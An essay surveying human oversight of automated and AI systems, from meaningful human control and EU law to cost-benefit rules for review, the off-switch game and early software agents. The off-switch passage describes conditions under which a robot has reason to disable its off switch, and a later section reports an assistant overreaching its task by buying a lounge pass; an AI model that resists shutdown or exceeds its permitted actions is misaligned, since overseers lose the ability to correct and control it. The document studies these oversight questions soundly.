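Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what kind of control would close the gap. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for an act if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They then extend the theory to processes that run partly through machines and arrive at two necessary conditions for such control.

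**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. It is judged by what the system would do in different circumstances. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of its wolf pictures. It would classify a husky in the snow as a wolf, so it was not tracking the animal, however well it scored on the original photographs. A weapon that picked out fighters by some accidental feature of its training pictures would fail in the same way.

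**Tracing** means that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who could understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly blame them for its effects. That person need not be in control at the crucial moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of driving safely at the time of a crash, but is still responsible for it because they decided to drink before driving.

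Tracing requires at least one person who both understands what a system can do and accepts responsibility for its use, so it can fail even when everyone involved means well. A weapon's programmers might know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do.

On this theory, having a person in the loop is not enough for control, and it is not always necessary. Someone who presses "fire" whenever a light comes on is in the loop without having control. A commander who understood a system thoroughly and restricted it to suitable conditions might have control without approving each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not think that the robots of the time could meet the tracking condition on an open battlefield, but they did not rule it out for later ones. They would also allow people to change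 the system's surroundings. A driverless car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it has its own lane.

Control in this sense does not make an action right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack could satisfy both conditions, and a court would then know whom to convict. It is harder to decide whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a driverless car should follow the traffic rules rather than its owner's private reading of them, but in many cases there are no agreed rules to follow.

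### Hesitation and changing one's mind

The responsibility argument, then, can allow a machine to act without waiting, provided people have done enough beforehand. Some philosophers value the wait itself.

In *Time and Free Will* (1889), the French philosopher Henri Bergson objected to picturing a choice as a traveller comparing two fixed routes at a fork in the road. He thought that people change while they hesitate, that their options change with them, and that a free act grows out of this process. In his essay *The Possible and the Real* (1930), he described time as a delay that keeps everything from happening at once and so leaves room for something new.

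Suppose a manager drafts a letter dismissing an employee who keeps arriving late, but waits until morning to send it. Overnight, the manager remembers that the lateness began when the employee's bus route changed. The manager already knew this, but only now sees it as relevant to the decision. A system that automatically dismissed the employee at the fifth late arrival would have followed its rule correctly, but nobody would have considered the bus route.

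Alia Al-Saji, a philosopher at McGill University, applies Bergson's philosophy to prejudice in *A Phenomenology of Hesitation* (2014). Al-Saji argues that racist habits of seeing work quickly and go unnoticed, so a person who sees a stranger as threatening takes the threat to be a fact about the stranger. Hesitating can interrupt the habit long enough for the person to notice it. Al-Saji does not treat all hesitation as good, since societies also teach some people to hesitate over things that others do with confidence.

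The manager might just as easily have spent the night collecting more grievances. AI models also often improve an answer when they have longer to work on it. Bergson's argument is therefore strongest for decisions that should express a particular person's judgement, such as an apology or a decision to forgive, and gives little reason to prefer a person for technical questions such as whether a bolt will hold.

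Joseph Weizenbaum drew a firmer boundary in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), arguing that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. He meant work that depends on respect, understanding and wisdom, and uses whose side effects are irreversible and hard to foresee. Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist, had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. It disturbed him that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy.

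Weizenbaum reports that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point. He argued that a machine should not judge people, even if its verdicts looked sensible, because its judgements would rest on a history no human being shares.

Leaving the decision to a judge can harm prisoners, which Weizenbaum's readers may overlook. If a formula predicts better than a judge, as the studies of clinical prediction suggest it sometimes does, some prisoners stay in jail because of the judge's errors. They might reasonably prefer the formula. A court could give the judge the formula's estimate and still leave the sentence to the judge, but this helps only if the judge uses the estimate well.

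### Advisers and agents

The same disagreement has returned with AI agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much control the user gives up, from programs in which the model's output has no effect on what happens next to systems that write and run new code by themselves. It argues that the risks to people grow with each step, because errors and security failures can spread further before anyone intervenes. Its historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack and people found the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. As in Petrov's case, they relied heavily on a second source of evidence.

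Their conclusion rules out only fully autonomous agents. It does not require a person's approval at every step, and it leaves open a wide range of partly autonomous agents, where most of the practical choices lie.

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, compares AI advisers with autonomous agents in a 2025 essay in Gulf Times and The Japan Times. An adviser gives a person tailored recommendations and leaves the decision to them, while an autonomous agent decides on their behalf. Acemoglu prefers advisers, partly because people learn and discover what they want by making decisions, and partly because he expects autonomous agents to replace more workers.

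Acemoglu's most original argument is about bargaining. Suppose a component costs 60 to make and is worth 100 to the only buyer, so a sale creates a gain of 40 for the two companies to divide. If the buyer's agent will never pay more than 61, and the seller knows this, the seller's best choice is to accept a gain of 1. Human buyers seldom go that far, because they care about their reputations and most lack the nerve. But a company, he points out, could train an agent to hold to such a limit every time.

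If the seller has a similar agent that never accepts less than 99, there is no sale, and both companies lose their share of the 40. Acemoglu compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither can swerve, they crash. At first, only some companies would have such agents, and those companies would take more from everyone else. Once everyone had them, many more disputes would end in breakdown. An adviser might recommend the same hard line, but the person deciding could still abandon it.

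The logic is sound for agents that cannot give way, but Acemoglu offers no evidence that companies will build them. A company that loses enough sales has a reason to allow its agent some flexibility. Human negotiators can also be stubborn, or can claim that the computer won't let them go lower. Still, keeping a person in charge has a drawback, because an opponent who knows that a person can relent may wait. A company that keeps its human negotiator can therefore lose to one that uses an inflexible agent.

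### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

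A company could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score for a loan applicant whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the two companies could divide the work so that the applicant had no protection. The court did not specify exactly how strongly a lender must draw on a score.

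Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. In most cases a person on the loop is enough, because the article doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output. For some biometric identification, however, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

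Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the AI Act shortly before then. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for the other high-risk group, AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

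### The moral crumple zone

Rules like these can also harm the person they put in charge. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares some human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

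One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the confused crew stalled the aircraft. The pilots made serious errors, but automation had left them with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, and then handed them control at one of the worst possible moments. Public accounts focused on the pilots, although control had been spread across the crew, the aircraft's designers and the airline.

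A powerful objection to the responsibility argument is that if a person is in the loop so that someone can answer for the result, an organisation can meet the requirement by hiring someone to blame. Sparrow raised a version of this concern when he warned against punishing commanders for choices they did not control. Tracing partly answers the objection because it requires a person who understands the system.

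Petrov nearly became a crumple zone, taking the blame for the system's failure, even though he was right. Forden and his co-authors report that Petrov believed investigators wanted to blame him for the false alarm so that nobody had to admit the military had rushed a flawed system into service. He received an official reprimand for mistakes in the logbook.

Elish's objection weakens the safety argument less. A reviewer who catches one serious error in fifty is useful even if the employer unfairly blames them for the other forty-nine. But unfair blame may make reviewers less useful, because someone who expects to be punished for wrongly overruling a machine, but not for agreeing with it, has a good reason to agree.

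The AI Act is meant to give overseers some real power. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not mention time, though a court might decide that "support" includes it.

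## The case for pausing only where a pause is worth its cost

Overseers have limited time, so an organisation can have them glance at every action or study a few closely. People who take a middle position in this debate prefer the second option. They want humans to decide in advance what a system may do without pausing for review, and to save their attention for actions that are grave or hard to undo.

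An organisation can then use a short calculation to tell which actions are worth pausing, although some of the numbers required are hard to find.

### When a review pays

Suppose a system proposes an action that has a probability *p* of being wrong. A wrong action does harm *H*, and a good one brings benefit *B*. If the system simply goes ahead, the average result is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *H*

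Now add a reviewer, who catches a share *d* of the wrong actions but also refuses a share *f* of the good ones. Each review costs *c* in delay and attention. The average result becomes

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *d*) × *H* − *c*

The review pays if the second result is larger than the first, which happens when

*p* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B* + *c*

A pause is justified when the harm that the reviewer prevents on average outweighs the good actions the reviewer refuses and the time the review takes.

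Suppose one action in a hundred is wrong, a good action is worth £10, and a review costs £1. The reviewer refuses 3% of good actions and catches 13.6% of wrong ones, which is how often paid testers stopped a dangerous command in a study described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Each review then costs about £1.30 on average, including the value lost when good actions are refused. If a wrong action does £10,000 of harm, each review prevents an average of £13.60 of harm and is worth its cost. If a wrong action does £100 of harm, each review prevents about 14p of harm and costs more than nine times what it saves. Reviews break even when a wrong action does about £950 of harm.

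The answer changes if an automated checker examines each action first. The checker in the same study caught nearly everything the testers caught, so a person reviewing after it would have added only 6 catches in 1,053. That reduces *d* from 0.136 to about 0.0057.

| Harm if the action is wrong | Average harm a person prevents alone | Average harm a person prevents behind the checker | Cost of the review |
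|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | £0.14 | £0.006 | £1.30 |
| £10,000 | £13.60 | £0.57 | £1.30 |
| £1,000,000 | £1,360 | £57 | £1.30 |

Once the automated checker has run, a person's review is worth its cost only when a mistake would cost more than about £23,000. This fits Anthropic's advice. The company made automated checking the default for most users of its coding agent, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on.

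Both values of *d* come from measurements, though the testers were not guarding their own files. The value of *f* is a rough stand-in, because it is the share of all permission requests that the agent's users refuse, and some of those refusals were surely right. The values of *p*, *H*, *B* and *c* are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

*d* also falls during a session. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. For a person working alone, that drop would raise the break-even harm from about £760 to about £2,600. Asking people about trivial actions therefore makes them less likely to catch serious ones.

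A review can be worth its cost even when the action remains a bad idea. In the £10,000 example, the system risks an average loss of £100 to gain an average of £9.90. The reviewer reduces the loss to about £86, but the action is still not worth taking. To make it worthwhile, a reviewer with the same costs would have to catch more than 91% of the mistakes. An organisation without such a reviewer should find a safer way to do the job, or not let the system do it.

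### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research program that read each email as a user opened it and estimated how likely the user was to want an appointment. The program could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in the details.

Under Horvitz's rule, each option has one score for when the user wants the appointment and another for when they don't. The program weights the two scores by their probabilities and picks the option with the highest average. Suppose that:

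- acting scores 1 if the user wants the appointment and 0 if not;
- doing nothing scores 0.2 if the user wants it and 1 if not;
- asking scores 0.8 either way, because a question is a small nuisance.

If the probability that the user wants the appointment is *q*, acting scores an average of *q*, doing nothing scores 1 − 0.8*q*, and asking scores 0.8. The program should do nothing when *q* is below 25%, ask when it is between 25% and 80%, and act when it is above 80%. If an unwanted appointment did more damage and scored −3, the program should act only when *q* was above 95%.

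The scores also depend on the user's circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, so the program should require a higher likelihood that the user wants the window before opening it. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, so it should act sooner.

LookOut could also take a smaller step when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user choose. If the user ignored a question, the program withdrew it and made no appointment. By Baum and Laux's test, the user was in the loop whenever the program displayed a question.

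### What a veto is worth

Asking a person is useful only if their answer is informative. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a robot that is meant to benefit a person but is unsure what the person wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth *u* to the person, who knows that value, and switching off is worth 0.

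If the person judges perfectly, the veto is worth

E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0)

where E means the average over the robot's beliefs. The first term is the result of waiting, because the person allows the action only when it is worth more than nothing. The second is the best the robot can do alone, which is to act if the average looks good and otherwise switch off.

If the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average. A perfect judge would veto the action whenever it was worth −6, replacing that loss with 0 and raising the average to 5, so the veto is worth 3. The value of such a veto is never negative, and it is zero when the robot already knows whether the action is good.

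Real people make mistakes. If the person in this example decides wrongly a share *e* of the time, the veto is worth 3 − 8*e*. At an error rate of 25% it still adds 1, but above 37.5% the robot would serve the person better by not asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

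They also model a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about *u* follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as the person's choices more closely follow the true value of the action. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person pressed the switch at random.

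A robot that is very sure of itself and expects people to be unreliable has a reason to disable its off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality. Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it then could not identify useful plans to propose.

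For an action worth taking without review, the game and the earlier calculation give the same value, *p* × *H*, for adding a perfect reviewer with no downside. But the game assumes that waiting never does harm and that the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. The game therefore supports asking people who judge well, but offers little guidance on how often to ask them.

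### Limits on actions that people can undo

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) turns the middle position into rules for AI systems that write, defend and test software. An accountable person sets an "action envelope", a list of things the system may do without approval and the bounds on each. The system acts at full speed inside the envelope, but a supervisor can stop it and later audits a sample of its actions. The system needs approval for any action outside the envelope, and if there is no time to get approval, it must not take the action.

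The envelope depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether people can undo it, whether there is time for a competent review, whether an independent check exists, and whether an attacker could influence the action. Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important factor because "reversibility converts an error into a cost". Being able to undo an action lowers *H* in the earlier calculation.

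For example, a defence system may block a suspicious source by itself if the block expires automatically. It may install a patch on a few machines if the patch has passed a fixed set of tests and the machines can return to the old version automatically. But new code that controls who can log in should need approval from a person, who should form a view of the code before seeing the machine's recommendation. Only people may change the limits on what the system can do by itself.

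Ghanem is less worried than most advocates of oversight about removing people from individual actions. In a 2025 competition that prohibited human help, automated systems found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted in software. On this view, people still decide what the system is for, answer for it, and are able to halt it from outside.

The ability to undo an action helps only if someone or something notices the mistake. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports tests of a coding system that had no approver but let the agent reverse its own changes. The agent did so in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It reversed nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. The agent may have reversed the mistakes that were easiest to spot, so the gap probably overstates how much undoing helped. About a third of the dangerous runs ended in harm even though the agent could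 have reversed its changes.

### Choosing the moment

The timing of a pause can matter as much as the number of pauses. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed, or output per unit of time, from pace, or how that speed varies over time. It uses "deliberate pacing" to mean adjusting when and how an agent proceeds so that people can still influence what matters. A stock exchange does something similar when it halts trading after a sharp fall.

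Their example is an agent that picks a software component and then builds on it. By the time a developer reviews the choice, several other parts and their tests depend on it, and changing it means redoing them all. If the agent had paused just before committing to the component, changing the choice would have taken little work. A much earlier pause might have come before anyone knew enough to choose.

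Reichel and colleagues also point out that programmers who wrote their own code could think while they wrote it. When agents write the code, the writing takes minutes, but a person still needs time to think. This strengthens the case for planned pauses, but deliberate pacing is still an untested research proposal. It draws on a review of 20 sources about slower software development, 12 of them from outside academic publishing.

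Some evidence addresses the narrower question of how often to check a task with many steps. Early mistakes can spoil everything that follows. If an agent gets each of 30 steps right 97% of the time, it completes only about 40% of its runs without a mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) note in *When Should Users Check?* that Horvitz's rule covers single decisions, and they extend the idea to sequences.

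The researchers first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result looked wrong, people usually went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Frequent checks shorten the search and the repair but also take time. The researchers' model works backwards from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimise the total expected time. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the others 85% to 90%. Under the resulting schedule, the user checks after the second and third steps, then not again until the end.

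In a test with 48 people, this kind of schedule cut the time to finish by about 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred it. The researchers scripted the agents' mistakes. Because their model accounts only for time, it suits work an agent can redo, such as editing a picture, but is little help with a payment that nobody can reverse.

How carefully people review may also depend on what they are reviewing. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people may also think harder about a whole plan than about one command in a long series.

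### Making institutions justify the system first

The calculation so far depends on knowing the reviewer's skill, which governments often don't know. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. These policies depend on people being able to do this, but most research suggests that they can't do it reliably. Green argues that such policies do damage because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it.

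Green proposes a two-stage process in which an agency must first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be off limits however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision requires individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make routine decisions largely by itself, and an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need judgement. In intermediate cases, people should decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

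If the agency planned to rely on overseers, it would have to show that they can do the job. Researchers would test the arrangement on members of the public and then on the officials who would use it, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the agency's case and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which city departments need the council's approval.

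An agency would have to measure the calculation's *d* before claiming any benefit from it. The proposal also partly addresses Elish's complaint about moral crumple zones, because it would move responsibility from the official at the screen to the leaders who chose the system.

The main weakness of this process is that it keeps people in charge by default until the evidence arrives, which does harm where they decide worse than a formula would, as judges and clinicians sometimes do. Green replies that an agency can improve its decisions in ways other than buying an algorithm. That is true, but it doesn't help someone an official wrongly refuses during the trials. The process also works less well for a company whose agents change every month than for a benefits office that may use the same system for years.

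### Where the method is weakest

The calculation is least reliable for the actions that matter most. Organisations estimate *p* by counting mistakes, and grave mistakes are rare. In the £1,000,000 example with an automated checker, human review is worth its cost if more than about one action in 4,400 is wrong. To be reasonably confident that the true rate is lower, an organisation would have to watch about 13,000 similar actions without seeing a mistake. *H* can be even harder to estimate, since nobody has a good estimate of the cost of a war that starts by accident. The people making the estimates may also want the system approved.

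An organisation can sometimes decide whether to pause by calculating how much harm would justify it, then asking whether the action could plausibly do that much. A command that might delete every customer's records clearly could, even without a precise figure. The answer will remain unclear for many moderately risky actions, and pausing for all of them would wear out the reviewers.

A different problem with pre-set limits is that the people who write them cannot foresee everything, such as the glare that set off Petrov's alarm. Limits on effects work better than limits on situations, because a £500 spending cap works whatever has confused the agent. But whether an effect can be reversed still depends on the situation. Blocking an internet address for an hour is usually harmless, unless a hospital is using it to send scans to a surgeon.

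People may also avoid setting firm limits when they have the chance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond its task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Some participants approved or refused each action. Others first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

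The people who wrote rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who decided case by case. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the first round of recruitment, so the comparison is not fully randomised. It is also better evidence about indecision than about firm limits, since the "never" rules stopped all 31 of the actions they covered. In practice, software would also have to recognise which rule applies. In a separate simulation of "never" rules, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked.

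Finally, many steps that are harmless on their own can together cause serious harm. An agent that may spend £20 without asking can spend £10,000 in 500 purchases, and the calculation would not justify a pause for any of them. A limit on total spending solves this case because money is easy to add up, but other totals are harder to track. For example, a program might read a hundred ordinary records that together reveal a person's illness. Reichel and colleagues also warn that developers can gradually lose their shared understanding of a system as agents change it. None of these changes justifies a pause on its own, but together they may leave the developers unable to judge later changes that do.

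## Where the idea of software that acts for its user came from

Researchers proposed in the 1950s that people should set limits and leave the details to software. By 1997, they had already had most of today's arguments about delegated agents, which are programs with authority to act for a user. Most of the inventors wanted to relieve people of chores, but they disagreed about which tasks were chores and which were decisions.

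### From the advice-taker to OLIVER

In a 1984 Scientific American article, Alan Kay, who led early work on windows and icons at the research centre Xerox PARC, wrote that the idea came from John McCarthy in the mid-1950s. He said Oliver Selfridge, McCarthy's colleague at MIT, coined the word "agent" a few years later. They imagined a program that could take a goal, work out the details, and ask a person for advice when it got stuck.

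Kay said in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The Machine That Changed The World; Interview with Alan Kay, 1990* that McCarthy expected networks to supply all human knowledge the way a power company supplies electricity. People would need help finding anything in them, so McCarthy proposed a program called the "advice-taker", an expert searcher that might be less clever than its user. The user would advise the program, which is roughly the reverse of how people now use chatbots.

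Licklider and Taylor's *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968) gives the best early description of a program that acts for its user, in about two pages. J.C.R. Licklider was a psychologist and computer scientist at MIT, and Robert Taylor ran the computing office of ARPA, the Pentagon agency that was planning the forerunner of the internet. They named the program OLIVER after Oliver Selfridge, and made the letters stand for "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder".

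OLIVER would handle minor matters that did not need its owner's attention. The owner could tell it whether to take notes on what they did, read and bought. It would know who the owner's friends were and who were only acquaintances, whom the owner admired, what the owner would do for whom and how urgently, and who could open which files. Some of the program would be the same for everyone. The owner could write or commission other parts, and the rest would develop as the program learned from experience.

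Licklider and Taylor left the main work to the software's owner. Most of their article is about people using computers to think through a problem together. They worried that leaders in recent international crises had considered at most a few dozen of their hundreds of options and had seldom looked more than two or three moves ahead, because events forced them to simplify "even when it is dangerous". They proposed helping people think faster and in more depth, and did not suggest that a machine should decide.

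Deciding whom to help first, however, takes judgement. If OLIVER put off a caller whom its owner ranked low, it would be relying on a ranking that the owner might have changed after hearing what the caller wanted.

### Negroponte's partner becomes a butler

Nicholas Negroponte, who ran the Architecture Machine Group at MIT, wanted a computer that could take part in design. In *Toward a Theory of Architecture Machines*, he described an architect and such a machine as two intelligent systems in dialogue. He thought that a machine that could work out its own method of finding a solution was probably the author of the answer. In his 1970 book *The Architecture Machine*, quoted in *Misfits and architecture machines*, he wrote that the dialogue would be so intimate that "only mutual persuasion and compromise" would produce ideas, which neither side could have reached alone.

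Negroponte admitted in the book that most of these machines did not exist. One of them, HUNCH, existed two years later. James Taggart designed the program to interpret a drawing as a person sketched it. *HUNCH 1972* (2018) explains that this reversed the usual arrangement, in which the user has to understand the software. In *Soft Architecture Machines*, Negroponte also considered a computer as a physical environment "that knows me".

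By the 1990s Negroponte was describing something closer to a servant. In a 1994 Wired column on "digital butlers", quoted in Elon University's archive of early internet predictions, he imagined an agent that would read every newspaper, catch every broadcast and write a personal summary. He also warned that the most trusted agents know the most about us, and pointed out that butlers and maids have testified against their employers.

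These two visions leave different things to the person. An architect who argues with a machine still has plenty to think about, while a butler that reads all the newspapers for its employer also chooses what the employer will think about that day, even if the reading seemed like a trivial task.

Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, disliked comparing computers to people. In the slides for a 1992 talk, *Ubiquitous Computing and Interface Agents*, he called the comparison "an appealing panacea, and so dangerous". He thought a computer should be more like an eyeball or a hand, which people use without noticing.

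### A film and a network

In 1987 Apple made a film about an imaginary tablet called the Knowledge Navigator, with some input from Kay. Willison (2024) describes the film in *Apple's Knowledge Navigator concept video (1987)*. In it, an agent named Phil speaks to the tablet's user, does research and manages a calendar. John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, showed the film at a conference on higher education. It was not based on working software. Other computer makers soon produced similar films.

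Kay (1989), in *User Interface*, expected people to work with agents that would act as "guide, as coach, and as amanuensis" (someone who takes dictation). Until then people had thought of the computer as a tool. Kay conceded that management sounds less heroic than wielding a sword, but he thought that managing complex processes had created civilisation and that users would find it just as interesting.

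General Magic, a company founded by former Apple employees, tried to build the network that travelling agents would need. An agent written in its Telescript language, released in 1994, could leave a handheld device, run on a ticket seller's computer, buy seats and come back with the details. Each agent carried a permit that capped its lifespan, its size and the resources it could use. These pre-set limits were similar to the action envelope that Ghanem proposes for today's systems.

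### How Maes's agents worked

Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok of the MIT Media Lab built agents that learned from their users. Existing systems needed either a user who would write rules, such as which folder each kind of email should go to, or an engineer who would enter a great deal of knowledge about the task. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, had the program watch the user and imitate what it saw. Maes presented the approach to a wider audience in a 1994 article, and the method is simple enough to follow in full:

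1. The agent records each situation and what the user did. For an email, the situation includes the sender, the recipients, the words in the subject line and whether the user has replied.
2. When a new email arrives, the agent calculates its "distance" from each remembered one. A feature counts for more if it has often gone with a particular action. If the user always files messages from one sender in the same folder, for example, the sender counts for a lot.
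3. The agent takes the closest few cases, say five, and predicts the action with the most support among them. Closer cases carry more weight.
4. It then calculates how confident it should be in that prediction.

The confidence score is

(1 − (*d*₁ / *n*₁) / (*d*₂ / *n*₂)) × (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / *N*

Here *d*₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and *n*₁ is the number of close cases with that action. *d*₂ and *n*₂ are the same figures for cases with any other action, and *N* is the number of cases consulted. A negative score counts as zero. The last part of the formula lowers the score when few of the cases consulted are close.

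Suppose the user filed four of the five closest emails under "Project", the nearest at a distance of 0.2, and deleted the other, at a distance of 0.5. The confidence is 1 − 0.05 / 0.5, or 0.9. If the user had filed three and deleted two, with the nearest of each at 0.3, the confidence would be 0.33.

The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. The agent suggests the action above the "tell-me" threshold and takes it without asking above the higher "do-it" threshold. With thresholds of 0.5 and 0.8, it would file the email in the first example and make no suggestion in the second. If a cautious user raised the do-it threshold to 0.95, the agent would ask before filing the first email. Maes and Kozierok suggested higher do-it thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. Horvitz later gave a rule for deriving such thresholds from the value of each outcome.

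Between the two thresholds, the user is in the loop. Above the do-it threshold, the agent acts and reports only when the user asks, which is level 8 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Seven calendar agents, tested on several months' worth of meeting problems, learned to make mostly correct predictions. They assigned high confidence to most of their correct predictions and low confidence to almost all of their mistakes. But the users were simulated, and Maes and Kozierok expected the agents to take longer to learn from real people, who are less consistent.

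The design also had a weakness that simulated users would not reveal. When a user approved a suggestion, the agent stored it as another example of what the user did. Someone who approved suggestions out of habit would therefore raise the agent's confidence without giving it any new information about what they wanted.

### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to popularise the term "virtual reality", thought that agents would change their users for the worse. In *Agents of Alienation* (1995), he called the idea "both wrong and evil". He argued that people defer to a program because it is supposed to be smart, and start to treat it like a person. They then begin to see themselves as similar to the program and limit themselves to its categories, without noticing what they have lost. He thought an agent makes this worse because it contains a model of the user, and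 the user gradually changes to fit what the model can represent.

Lanier's example was the Newton, Apple's handheld computer. He claimed that its owners contorted themselves to take simple notes and gave undue importance to tasks that fitted its database, such as "Call Mom!". In *My Problem with Agents* (1996), he added that many people already arrange their lives to score well in the crude databases that calculate credit ratings.

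If Lanier is right, better predictions don't prove that an agent has improved, because its user may have become more predictable instead. With real users, a chart of Maes's agents gaining confidence could look the same in both cases. Distinguishing them would require measuring how people's choices changed, ideally in comparison with a group that had no agents. Lanier had no such measurements and relied on his observations of people using computers.

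Lanier also predicted that advertisers would target agents. Once agents chose what people saw, "counter-agent agencies" would learn how the agents worked and design offers to attract them. Ordinary people with something to offer would lack that information, so they would become invisible. Agents would also resemble one another more than people do, which would narrow what everyone saw. He thought all this would be worse if agents shopped for medicine or a child's education.

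One reply is to let users see and edit the agent's model of them. Lanier said that this would satisfy him completely, but that the program would then no longer be an agent, so the dispute is partly about what "agent" means. Maes's users could set thresholds, correct mistakes and train the agent with invented examples. The agent explained its suggestions by showing them similar cases, but it still weighed those cases itself.

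### Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, had an alternative that he had named "direct manipulation" in 1982. In this style of software, people point at what they want, make small reversible changes, and see the result at once, as when they drag a file into a folder. Shneiderman and Maes (1997) debated in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* whether this style could cope with the growing web.

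Shneiderman showed a chart of about 4,700 young offenders in Maryland that plotted each person's age against the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and it was easy to see that many cases had taken longer. The researchers took some odd yellow lines on the chart for a bug, but when they clicked on them, they found people whom police had brought in on the same day, in the same county, for possessing drugs. Nobody had thought to look for drug raids, and Shneiderman doubted that a programmer could make an agent anticipate everything a person might notice in a chart.

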